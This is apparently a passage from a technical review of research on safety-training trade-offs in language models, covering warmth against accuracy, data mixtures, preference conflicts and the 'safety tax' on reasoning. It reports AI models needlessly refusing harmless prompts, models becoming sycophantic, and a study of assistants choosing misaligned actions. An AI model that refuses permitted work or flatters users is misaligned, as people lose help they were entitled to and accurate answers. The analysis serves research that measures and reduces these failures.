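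The subtraction also assumes that rewriting changes only the tone. A newer model rewrote responses from an older chatbot, so it may also have made them clearer or better organised. The MASK results show some sign of this, since both the warm and adaptive versions scored higher than the unrewritten version for all three models. If rewriting itself improves accuracy by R, then the warm model's accuracy minus the unrewritten model's is R + W, and the harm from warmth could be larger than it appears.

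### Explaining both results

In this experiment, D was probably small, and warmth, or something that came with it, probably caused most of the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues tested Qwen 32B under 18 conditions, made up of nine contexts, such as sadness or high stakes, each with and without a wrong suggestion. The warm model lost between 5 and 28 points depending on the condition, while the cold model stayed within 1.4 points of the original in every one. If W were zero and distribution shift had caused all of the warm model's losses, the cold style would have had to cancel a different loss almost exactly in each condition.

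D could still have been large in Shi and colleagues' experiment, because they trained smaller models much more heavily. They trained each model for one pass over 15,870 conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained their warm models for two passes over 1,617. Shi and colleagues also used twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Two of Shi and colleagues' models can also reason before answering, and training on ordinary chat responses may have disrupted that. Both teams could therefore be right about their own models.

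The teams also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The only model they share is Llama 3.1 8B, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that it lost just 0.25 points on plain questions. Its large losses came when users were sad or suggested wrong answers. Shi and colleagues didn't test their neutral model under those conditions. They built a test that adds emotional sentences to factual questions, but used it only on original models and models from a different training experiment.

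Their test of sycophancy could hardly have detected the problem either. It measures how often a model agrees with a user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research. The original Llama already agreed 96.3% of the time, so warmth could hardly make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues instead used questions with factual answers and measured how many more errors the models made when the user suggested a wrong answer.

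The prompt in Shi and colleagues' tests may also have hidden some of the effect. On ten of the eleven tests, the original Llama's scores match those under the prompt that forbids emotional language. If the fine-tuned models also received that prompt, they were instructed to suppress the style they had learned. The instruction can't have worked completely, since the warm Llama still scored 4.28 out of 5 for empathy on counselling questions, compared with 3.25 for the unrewritten version.

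Shi and colleagues tried to confirm their explanation with training data that better matched the tests. They collected 4,803 examples, many from the tests' own training sets, and generated warm and adaptive responses to them. The warm Llama lost only 1 point on GSM8K and nothing on TriviaQA or TruthfulQA. The researchers attribute the smaller losses to the closer match between data and tests. But this dataset is less than a third the size of the other, which could have reduced the losses regardless of its content, and practice on GSM8K problems could have offset any accuracy lost to warmth.

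This experiment also has no neutral version, so it can't give a value for W. The adaptive models can't serve as the neutral control, because their training data also taught them to be firm when a user was wrong. With the task-matched data, the warm models scored 7 to 29 points below the adaptive ones on MASK. With the ShareGPT data, they scored 3 to 28 points below the adaptive models but 2 to 15 points above those trained on the unrewritten data. Whether warmth seems to help or harm honesty therefore depends on which control is used.

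Shi and colleagues' paper dates only from October 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply yet, and there seems to be no second study with a neutral control.

### A design that could settle the dispute

In a crossed design, investigators train a separate model on each combination of two or more factors to see whether the effect of one depends on another. Here, the factors are the style of the responses and how closely the data matches the tests. The responses would be warm, cold, unrewritten, or rewritten without a change in tone. The neutral rewrite is needed to separate the effect of warmth from that of rewriting. Each style would be paired with two datasets of the same size, one of long ShareGPT conversations and one of single questions similar to those in the tests.

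For each dataset, W is the warm model's score minus the score of the model trained on neutral rewrites. Suppose W is −6 points on the ShareGPT data and −1 on the matched questions. Warmth itself then lowers accuracy, but most of the loss depends on the data, and the average of −3.5 would describe neither case well. If W is about zero on both and the models trained on unrewritten data still lose accuracy, Shi and colleagues are right that warmth isn't the cause. If W is −6 on both, matching the data to the tests doesn't help. That still wouldn't show that the conflict is intrinsic, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't claim that every method of teaching warmth would have the same effect.

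The number of training runs needed depends on how much scores vary between seeds. If the standard deviation is 2 points, it takes about five runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, or 40 runs per model with eight combinations. If it is 3 points, it takes about ten runs of each version, or 80 per model.

All the models should answer the same plain, sad and mistaken users in free text, with no system prompt that discourages warmth. People should also rate the warmth of the answers, to check that the training worked. Ibrahim and colleagues mainly used an automatic score, which measures how much higher a probability a small language model gives a text after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that this score agreed with people's judgements of empathy in only 31% of pairs, apparently because it favours short replies. This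 low agreement doesn't undermine Ibrahim and colleagues' result, because human raters also found that their warm models seemed warmer.

Finally, the investigator has to check the rewritten responses for factual changes. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a random sample of 50 warm responses with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, up to about 6% of the full set, or more than 200 responses, could still contain errors. Cheung and Yang checked 100 of their rewrites, also based on ShareGPT, and found that 95 preserved the content. When a rewrite fails, the investigator should remove that conversation from every version of the dataset, so that the versions still differ only in style.

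The check should also cover agreement with the user. GPT-4o was told to reassure users and validate their feelings in the warm rewrites, and it may sometimes have softened a correction as well. Models trained on such responses would learn both to be warm and to leave mistakes uncorrected. Cheung and Yang found that warm responses written to calm a hostile user did less harm to safety than generic warm ones, so how much harm warmth does may depend on which warm responses a model learns from.

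## Changing the training data

Training data can make two traits conflict when the examples of one trait lack the other. The standard case is safety data that answers every harmful request with a bare refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". These answers are safe but not helpful. The rest of the training data consists of ordinary conversations with helpful answers, but few of them call for caution, so the model rarely sees an answer that shows both traits.

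A model trained only on bare refusals can fit its data equally well by refusing harmful requests, refusing anything that sounds dangerous, or refusing everything. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, found that such models quickly move towards refusing everything. They trained five models on Arabic refusals alone and tested them on 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. Three refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did by the thirtieth.

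If the data caused the conflict, better data should reduce it without any change to the training method or the model. An investigator can change the prompts, the responses or the proportions of the mixture.

### Changing the proportions

A mixture sweep trains the same model several times with different shares of each kind of data. The total amount of data and computing power should stay fixed, because otherwise a model that gets more examples of helpfulness also gets more training.

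*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three mixtures of 2,400 training examples each, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. The safety examples were harmful requests with safe responses. The other examples were harmless requests that sound dangerous, with responses that answer the harmless part and avoid or redirect the risky part. The table gives averages over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones.

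| Training data | Harmful answers (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Harmless requests only | 27.4 | 18.1 |

No model in the table beats another on both measures, so some trade-off remains. But replacing half of the safety examples cut needless refusals by 28.8 points and raised harmful answers by only 2.3. Replacing the other half cut needless refusals by another 9.6 points and raised harmful answers by 23. The model trained on the even mixture also did much better than choosing at random between the other two models for each prompt, which would give 14.7% harmful answers and 37.3% needless refusals. Most of the first model's needless refusals were therefore avoidable with only a small rise in harmful answers.

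*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Without harmless examples in the training data, attacks on its models succeeded 1.3% to 2.0% of the time, but needless refusals reached 54.7%. Adding harmless examples greatly reduced those refusals, while attacks succeeded 4.0% to 7.3% of the time.

The choice of test prompts can hide the trade-off. Li, Yu and colleagues chose their even mixture from a finer sweep that included two other splits of the same 2,400 examples. Models trained with 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 safety examples gave harmful answers 1.5%, 1.1% and 1.1% of the time, and refused needlessly 1.0%, 1.4% and 4.2% of the time. The even mixture shows almost no conflict on these tests, but their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. On tests from other sources, the model trained on the even mixture still refused 27.7%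 of harmless prompts.

A sweep is harder to interpret if the total amount of data changes. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples in every mixture, so the total grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500. Needless refusals fell from 11 of 34 test prompts (32.4%) with 10% general data to 2 (5.9%) with 50%, then rose to 4 (11.8%) with 60%. With so few prompts, the final rise could easily be chance. The large fall at the start is more convincing, but it could be due to the extra training as well as the changed proportions.

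The best proportions also depend on the model. In Zbib and colleagues' experiments, when refusals made up 5% of the data, ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of harmless ones, while Fanar refused 79.0% and 8.6%. With 20% refusals, Fanar refused 90.0% and 14.0%. Before this training it had refused 74.7% and 28.8%, so it improved on both measures. ALLaM also improved on both with its best mixture, while the other three models became safer but refused more harmless prompts. The amount of training varied between mixtures, so the proportions may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the original Fanar and ALLaM models were not on the front.

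### Same proportions, different examples

A sweep normally draws every mixture from the same pool of examples, so it can miss better examples of the same kind. In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) used an AI agent to choose both the proportions and the examples over five rounds. Each round started again from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and had a budget of one million tokens. The last three rounds all used 35% safety conversations, 45% harmless but borderline requests, and 20% instruction-following, but their safety scores were 4.46, 3.97 and 4.67 out of 5. Dou and Yang attribute the differences to the choice of examples, though they trained only one model per round, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

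They then compared the final model with the original and with a model trained on a random mixture of the same size. The table shows their results averaged over three kinds of attack and four tests of needless refusal.

| Model | Successful attacks (%) | Needless refusals (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 6.7 | 74.7 |
| Random mixture | 13.2 | 24.7 | 47.3 |
| Final chosen mixture | 34.7 | 6.1 | 78.2 |

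The model trained on the chosen mixture beat the original model on all three averages, so it became safer with no measured loss in helpfulness or instruction-following. But it was much less safe than the model trained on the random mixture, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing examples carefully would still avoid the losses at that level of safety.

Identical refusals in training data can have different effects depending on the requests they follow. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied safety examples added to the data used to fine-tune a chat model for another task. In one experiment, where every safety example had the same refusal sentence, examples with requests the model had previously answered unsafely protected it better than those with requests it already refused. They then developed a way to select examples by how far the model's own answer fell short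 of the safe one. With 1% safety examples added, a Llama model's average attack success rate across seven tasks was 59.23% when the examples were chosen randomly and 13.70% when they were chosen by this method.

### Filtering and rewriting responses

The conflict can lie in the pairs of responses that make up the preference data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 53.8% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions.

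Suppose response a is more helpful and response b is more harmless. Let z be β times how much more strongly the trained model favours a over b than the reference model does, measured in log-probabilities. The simplest way to train on both traits with DPO is to add the two losses with weights w and 1 − w:

−w log σ(z) − (1 − w) log σ(−z).

The derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − w, so the loss is lowest when σ(z) = w. With equal weights (w = 0.5), z is 0 and the model's preference between the two responses doesn't change. With w = 0.8, z is about 1.39 and the model learns to favour the more helpful but more harmful response. Training on this pair can't teach the model to write a response that is good on both traits, whatever the weights.

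Li, Zhang and colleagues trained models on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The front got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose, with two training methods and two pairs of traits. With 90% conflicting pairs, one of the methods did little better than no preference training. The amount of data can't explain the decline, but pairs on which the traits agree might also be easier to learn from for other reasons.

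The simplest remedy is to keep only the pairs in which the same response wins on both traits, an approach similar to Xu and colleagues' *Reward Consistency* (2025). On BeaverTails, this would discard more than half of the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that datasets with fewer conflicts gave a narrower front, so changing the weighting had less effect on the scores. Filtering can therefore improve the compromises in the middle of the front but make it harder to reach very high scores on one trait.

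Rewriting keeps the prompts and replaces the conflicting choice with a better one. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Train one model for each trait, and combine their predictions at several weightings to generate new responses to each prompt.
2. Have the combined models criticise each response and revise it.
3. Keep a revised response only if the models' own estimates rate it above both originals on every trait.
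4. Train with DPO to prefer the new response to each of the originals.

On BeaverTails, this improved the helpfulness reward by an average of 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by an average of 3.0 over the comparison methods. Two controls suggest that removing conflicts was responsible. Further training on the original conflicting pairs produced the worst results, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. When the original pairs did not conflict, the method brought no improvement.

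However, the new responses were not always better on both traits. An independent reward model rated the new BeaverTails responses much higher on harmlessness than the originals, but 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the more helpful originals. The models that wrote the responses also judged them, and may have overrated their helpfulness. Li, Zhang and colleagues leave using a stronger model to write the responses to future work.

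### Changing the prompts

Safety data in which every prompt is plainly harmful teaches a model little about being helpful, even if the safe responses are well written. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this by adding one harmless prompt, worded like an attack, for every harmful one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate on such harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the success rate of real attacks rose by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points. The added prompts also doubled the amount of data, which may account for some of the change.

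Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* and merged harmful and ordinary requests into single prompts. They developed this method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), in response to a test they had run on unmodified prompts with a Llama 3 model, using safety prompts from SafeRLHF and ordinary prompts from HelpSteer2.

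In that test, the model wrote 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. The team paired the safe answer that a reward model scored highest with the lowest-scoring unsafe answer, or with the lowest-scoring safe answer if none was unsafe. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, either one trait after the other or both together. They measured harmlessness as the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness as the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly ordinary requests on which the starting model scores 50%.

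| Training | Harmless (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| In sequence, 16 answers | 99.8 | 39.6 |
| In sequence, 32 answers | 97.9 | 34.4 |
| In sequence, 64 answers | 97.5 | 46.4 |
| Together, 16 answers | 99.5 | 54.4 |
| Together, 32 answers | 99.6 | 53.0 |
| Together, 64 answers | 99.4 | 54.3 |

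Training on the safety and helpfulness datasets together removed much of the conflict between the two traits, before any change to the prompts. Training on safety alone made the model much safer but less helpful. Training on both datasets made it safer and more helpful than either the starting model or the safety-only model. With 64 answers per prompt, joint training also beat training in sequence on both traits. In sequential training, the later stage contains no examples of the earlier trait, so its data doesn't directly protect what the model learned before.

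Huang, Lin and colleagues found that the model trained on both datasets was still about 14 points less helpful than the one trained for helpfulness alone, and sampling more answers did not close the gap. On safety prompts, more than 30% of the answers received the lowest helpfulness score on a five-point scale, and drawing 64 answers instead of 16 did not raise the scores. They concluded that the prompts limit how well an answer can do on both traits.

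MORA rewrites the prompts to remove this limit:

1. Find prompts on which the model's answers score poorly on one trait, such as safety prompts with unhelpful answers.
2. Have a language model merge each of these with a prompt that calls for the other trait, producing several versions.
3. Sample answers to each version, and keep versions for which some answers meet the requirements on the other traits and some don't.
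4. Choose the version with the largest gap on the target trait between the best answer that meets those requirements and the worst that doesn't, and train on that pair.

The team replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these examples and combined them with UltraFeedback. The resulting MORA model was 96.5% harmless with a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. It scored higher on both measures than ordinary DPO on mixed data (56.2% and 71.1%) and the rival with the best average (94.0% and 70.1%). In a separate experiment, adding up to 5,000 rewritten examples to 10,000 ordinary safety examples raised the win rate to as much as 73% while harmlessness stayed above 97%, although the extra examples also meant more training.

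### Does the prompt set the limit?

MORA's results show that the new data was better, but not that the old prompts had set a limit, because the method changed the prompts, the answers and the way of selecting pairs at once. The sampling test and the main comparison also used different helpfulness data, so the rise from 54.3% to 79.1% does not measure the effect of rewriting prompts.

The sampling test itself is weak evidence of a ceiling. If a model gives an unhelpful answer 30% of the time, about 30% of its answers will be unhelpful whether it writes 16 or 64. A larger sample should leave the distribution of scores unchanged, but it gives the model more chances to produce one excellent answer. If a good answer has probability p, the chance of getting at least one in N attempts is

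1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. A test for a ceiling should therefore be based on the best safe answer to each prompt rather than the distribution of all answers. If all 64 attempts at a prompt fail, that shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model's chance of success per attempt on that prompt is below about 4.6%.

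Samples also show only what one model tends to write. A model trained on bare refusals may almost never explain the risk and suggest a safe alternative, even if a person or a stronger model could easily do so. Safe-completion training rewards such answers and makes models more useful, which suggests that these answers are often possible.

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence that harmful prompts need not teach a model to refuse too much. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts only. Their reward scored each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the model learned to criticise and revise its first draft. They report greater safety than DPO gave with the same number of training steps, and false refusal rates up to 6.6% lower. Both the scoring and the training method changed, so the experiment doesn't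 isolate the effect of either, but it does show that both measures can improve without the prompts being rewritten.

Huang, Lin and colleagues are surely right about some prompts. No safe answer can fully satisfy a person who wants working malware, and a judge who scores only whether the person got it will give every safe answer a low score. But this doesn't explain why safety training made their model worse at AlpacaEval, where most requests are harmless and a helpful answer is usually safe. The model got worse there because of how the refusals generalised to other prompts.

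A better test would be to have people and a stronger model write safe answers to the safety prompts with the lowest helpfulness scores. If the same judge gave many of these answers high helpfulness scores, the prompts were not preventing safe answers from being helpful. Training on those answers with the original prompts would then show how much of MORA's gain was possible without rewriting the prompts.

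### Adding data during pretraining

All of these experiments change the data at the end of training, when the model already has strong habits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text about AI in the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it.

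The team tested the models with 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions for which the team had written matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on the rest. Filtering out most text about AI cut them less, to 31% and 22% respectively. The benefit lasted through identical later chat and safety training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added documents.

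Adding the documents lowered some test scores, and the effect depended partly on when they were added. The table shows scores after the later training for models given the documents throughout the original training, only in its last tenth, or in a short extra stage at the end. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and ARC Easy contains school science questions.

| Test (% correct) | No added documents | Throughout | Last tenth | Extra stage |
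|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| Average of seven tests | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. The average loss is only 2 to 4 points, but scores on ARC Easy and PIQA fell by 11 points when the documents were spread throughout. Adding them in the extra stage avoided most of those losses and was almost as effective, with 15.2% misaligned choices after later training compared with 13.2%. However, MMLU fell by 6 points instead of 2.

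Some of the capability loss may therefore depend on timing, but the evidence is weak. Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours to train, so the team did not repeat runs with new seeds. They had also trained a model on the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems behaving badly, which would have been a useful control, but they left it out of the capability comparison. If that model lost as much ability, the likely cause would be synthetic text in general rather than descriptions of good behaviour.

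### When changing the data makes no difference

If the conflict remains after the data changes, the investigator should first check that the new data differs as intended, for example by counting the bare refusals or measuring the preference-pair conflict rate again. The result also needs a confidence interval that accounts for variation between training runs. Suppose safety training lowers accuracy by 10 points, and rewriting the responses recovers 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1 to 3. The rewriting probably recovered no more than 3 points, so most of the loss has another cause or needs a different change to the data. An interval from −8 to 10 would be too wide to support a conclusion, because the rewriting could have recovered the whole loss or made it worse.

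A flat result also applies only to the kind of change the investigator made. Changing the proportions doesn't test whether better responses would help, and using better responses from the model itself doesn't test whether a stronger writer's responses would. If all of these changes leave the loss about the same, the data is a less likely cause, but the training method or the model's size could still be responsible.

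*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones and updated all of the model's weights. More general data preserved more ability but reduced the gain in safety, and none of the proportions tested avoided the trade-off. The paper calls the trade-off inherent, but also reports that training low-rank adapters for safety preserved the model's general performance. The trade-off therefore depended on the training method, even though changing the data proportions did not remove it.

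## Changing the training method

Several teams have changed how they train models to try to prevent the loss of reasoning ability after safety training. Some researchers already treat this loss as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, a definition that rules out any counterexample.

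### The original recipe

Huang and colleagues, who named the safety tax, used two datasets for training. DirectRefusal was their set of stock refusals, and SafeChain contained long reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They made five passes over 1,000 examples from each, updating all of the weights.

The average accuracy of s1.1-32B across three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after training on DirectRefusal, and to 56.3% after training on SafeChain. On AIME, a contest of 30 mathematics problems, the model solved 12 problems before training on DirectRefusal and 4 after.

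Training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's GPQA score by 7 points but DeepSeek32B's by only 1. Since a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, Huang and colleagues guessed that familiar text does less damage. However, DeepSeek32B's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so its GPQA score may have dropped less because the training had so little effect.

### Changing the weights in fewer directions

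Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that low-rank adapters preserved most reasoning ability at similar safety. They trained the adapters on DirectRefusal and saved a copy of each model after every pass over the data, so they could compare adapters with full fine-tuning at many levels of safety instead of one.

They also estimated how many directions full fine-tuning changes, using stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It roughly counts the directions that matter. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the changes from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. A rank-1 adapter changes each matrix in a single direction, yet it gave the best or nearly the best combinations of safety and reasoning of any rank they tried. Adapters in only 16 middle layers, out of 48, did almost as well as adapters in every layer.

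Part of the original loss was probably refusal rather than lost skill. Coding tests often supply the opening line of each answer, which pushes a model to write code it would otherwise refuse to write. Without this line, fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming questions, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed it. They suspect the line explains why an earlier study found that safety training did not harm coding.

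Their theory uses a linear model that learns a base task and then a new one. The two tasks depend on different input directions, so one set of weights could do both almost perfectly. But the new task's data contain a little noise in the directions that the base task uses. Full fine-tuning fits the new data best by setting the weights for those directions to zero, which erases the base task.

An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. If the new task needs r₀ of them, the adapter uses the other r − r₀ to erase the largest parts of the base task. The loss on the base task is then at most about

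C(r − r₀)/d,

where C is the loss of a model that knows nothing about the base task, and d is the stable rank of the base task's weights. With one direction too many, the bound is 83% of C if d is 1.2, but less than 1% of C if d is 118.5. Adapters should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model to refuse. Adapters no longer gave a good balance between safety and the model's scores on language tasks. That fits the theory if following instructions is simpler than reasoning, but they didn't measure how complex either ability is, and the model was much smaller.

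Results from larger chat models are mixed. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, full fine-tuning on refusals cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 18.30% to 0.05% but lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 45.8% to 32.6%. Fine-tuning with adapters cut the attack success rate to 0.45% and left the MATH-500 score almost unchanged at 45.6%.

Sun and colleagues, whose alignment-tax results for Llama appeared earlier, found that training with adapters reduced instruction-following more than full fine-tuning did. After supervised safety training, the Qwen2.5 chat model scored about 6 points lower on IFEval with adapters than with full fine-tuning. The adapter version was also about 5 points safer on StrongReject, so the two versions aren't perfectly matched on safety. For Llama, the two methods gave almost equal safety on StrongReject, and the IFEval gap was the same.

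These findings are compatible. A low rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not which directions or how far, so an adapter can preserve a model's mathematical ability and still damage its instruction-following.

### Training on the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tested Huang and colleagues' guess about familiar text. The researchers had s1.1-7B rewrite the thoughts and answers in three safety datasets in its own words. They kept the original wording when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions instead of following them. They then trained the same model on either the original or the rewritten examples.

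The table gives the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests and average rate of safe answers on three safety tests. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are datasets in which the model reasons about whether a request is harmful. QLoRA trains low-rank adapters on a compressed copy of the model.

| Training | Reasoning, original wording (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safety, original wording (%) | Safety, rewritten (%) |
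|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| DirectRefusal with QLoRA | 58.0 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 98.7 |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% for reasoning and 38.3% for safety. With full fine-tuning, rewriting the examples recovered much of the lost reasoning performance on two of the datasets, but reasoning scores remained at least 9 points below the starting score on all three. The 32-billion-parameter model had a similar result. Its reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and to 60.1% after training on the rewritten ones.

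The QLoRA model trained on rewritten examples was almost as safe as the fully fine-tuned model that scored 18.5% for reasoning, yet its reasoning average was 1.4 points higher than before safety training. That gain could be noise, but a loss anywhere near 39 points clearly wasn't necessary to reach that level of safety.

The other QLoRA model scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three safety tests, so the training probably had little effect. The result therefore doesn't show that adapters avoid the tax on the original wording. A higher learning rate might have made the model safer; Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters did improve safety when trained on the original DirectRefusal examples.

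The researchers argue that mismatched text causes the tax. Raising the share of rewritten examples in a 600-example training set from 0% to 100% increased accuracy on MATH500 from 29.0% to 66.4%. The trained models' answers also became more similar to the original model's. But they measured this similarity on the same mathematics questions, where a model that replies with a stock refusal will score badly and sound unlike the original, whatever made it refuse.

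Rewriting also replaced DirectRefusal's single repeated thought with many different ones, and this variety may itself have helped. The small gain on STAR-1, which already contained varied reasoning, is consistent with that explanation. Having a different model rewrite the examples would help separate the effect of variety from the effect of matching the target model's own style. If its rewrites were equally varied but less effective, the style match would be the more likely cause.

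Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that text the model wrote itself can still cause a tax if it is fixed before training. The model changes during training, so it learns from answers that it might no longer give. Their method, OPSA, works on new answers instead:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model to act as a teacher. Give the teacher an extra instruction, which asks for refusal if the request is harmful and for help if it is harmless.
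2. Have the model being trained answer the request without that instruction.
3. At each token of this answer, compare the probabilities that the teacher and the model give to every possible next token.
4. Train the model to reduce the KL divergence between them.

Where the teacher and the model already agree, the divergence is small, so training changes the model little. On harmful requests, they disagreed most in the first ten tokens, where an answer usually starts to refuse or comply. Ordinary supervised training instead pushes the model towards every token of the example, including tokens that have little to do with safety.

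Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that also uses the model's own answers but generates them all before training. For both, they used prompts from SafeChain and full fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the average rate of harmful answers on three safety tests.

| Model | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning, ThinkSafe (%) | Reasoning, OPSA (%) | Harmful before (%) | Harmful, ThinkSafe (%) | Harmful, OPSA (%) |
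|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

Averaged over the five models, the tax was about 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. Four of the five also gave fewer harmful answers with OPSA than with ThinkSafe, so the lower tax did not come from weaker safety training.

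However, the average conceals a loss in mathematics. Scores on GSM8K and MATH500 fell in all five models, and the smallest model lost 11.6 points on MATH500. In the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, large gains in programming outweighed the losses elsewhere. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 82.9% to 93.3%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on new answers either. OPSA learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, while ThinkSafe learns only from the tokens in its examples. Fu and colleagues also chose OPSA's refusal instruction from 30 candidates by checking how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In all three models they tested, instructions with higher success rates generally led to safer models after training. A matched control would use the same teacher and instruction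 on answers generated before training.

### Protecting other abilities directly

Another approach is to remove the part of each safety update that would affect other abilities. Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, with a safety loss of x² and a general loss of (y − x)². Training starts at x = 1 and y = 2, where both losses are 1. The safety loss doesn't depend on y, so ordinary safety training changes only x and ends at x = 0 and y = 2. This lowers the safety loss to 0 but raises the general loss to 4.

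Orthogonal gradient projection avoids this damage. A gradient is a list of how fast a loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Let g be the safety gradient, and let u be the general gradient scaled to length 1. Training then follows

g − (g·u)u

instead of g. At the starting point, g is (2, 0) and u is (−1, 1)/√2, so the projected gradient is (1, 1). Training lowers x and y together until x = 0 and y = 1. The safety loss reaches 0 as before, and the general loss stays at 1.

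In a real model, the general gradient changes as the weights do, so each step protects the general loss only approximately. Sun and colleagues recalculate this gradient every few steps from small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples. They trained the Qwen2.5 chat model with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with and without projection. The model scored 63.96 on IFEval with projection and 51.94 without it, compared with 64.33 originally. Projection changed safety only slightly, raising the StrongReject score from 95.53 to 97.14 and lowering the WildChat score from 65.8 to 63.6. The MMLU score did not recover, and was 1.5 points lower with projection than without it.

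The method protects only the abilities that the reference examples cover. In a test with DPO, projection based only on truthfulness examples kept the SimpleQA score at 3.17%, close to the original 3.33%, but the score fell to 1.94% when projection used only helpfulness examples. A developer therefore has to know in advance which abilities are at risk.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of each layer instead of a general loss. Let W be a layer's weights, K the inputs it receives on general text, and Δ the change from safety training. If ΔK = 0, then

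(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer gives the same outputs on that text as before. The changes that satisfy this condition are said to lie in the null space of K.

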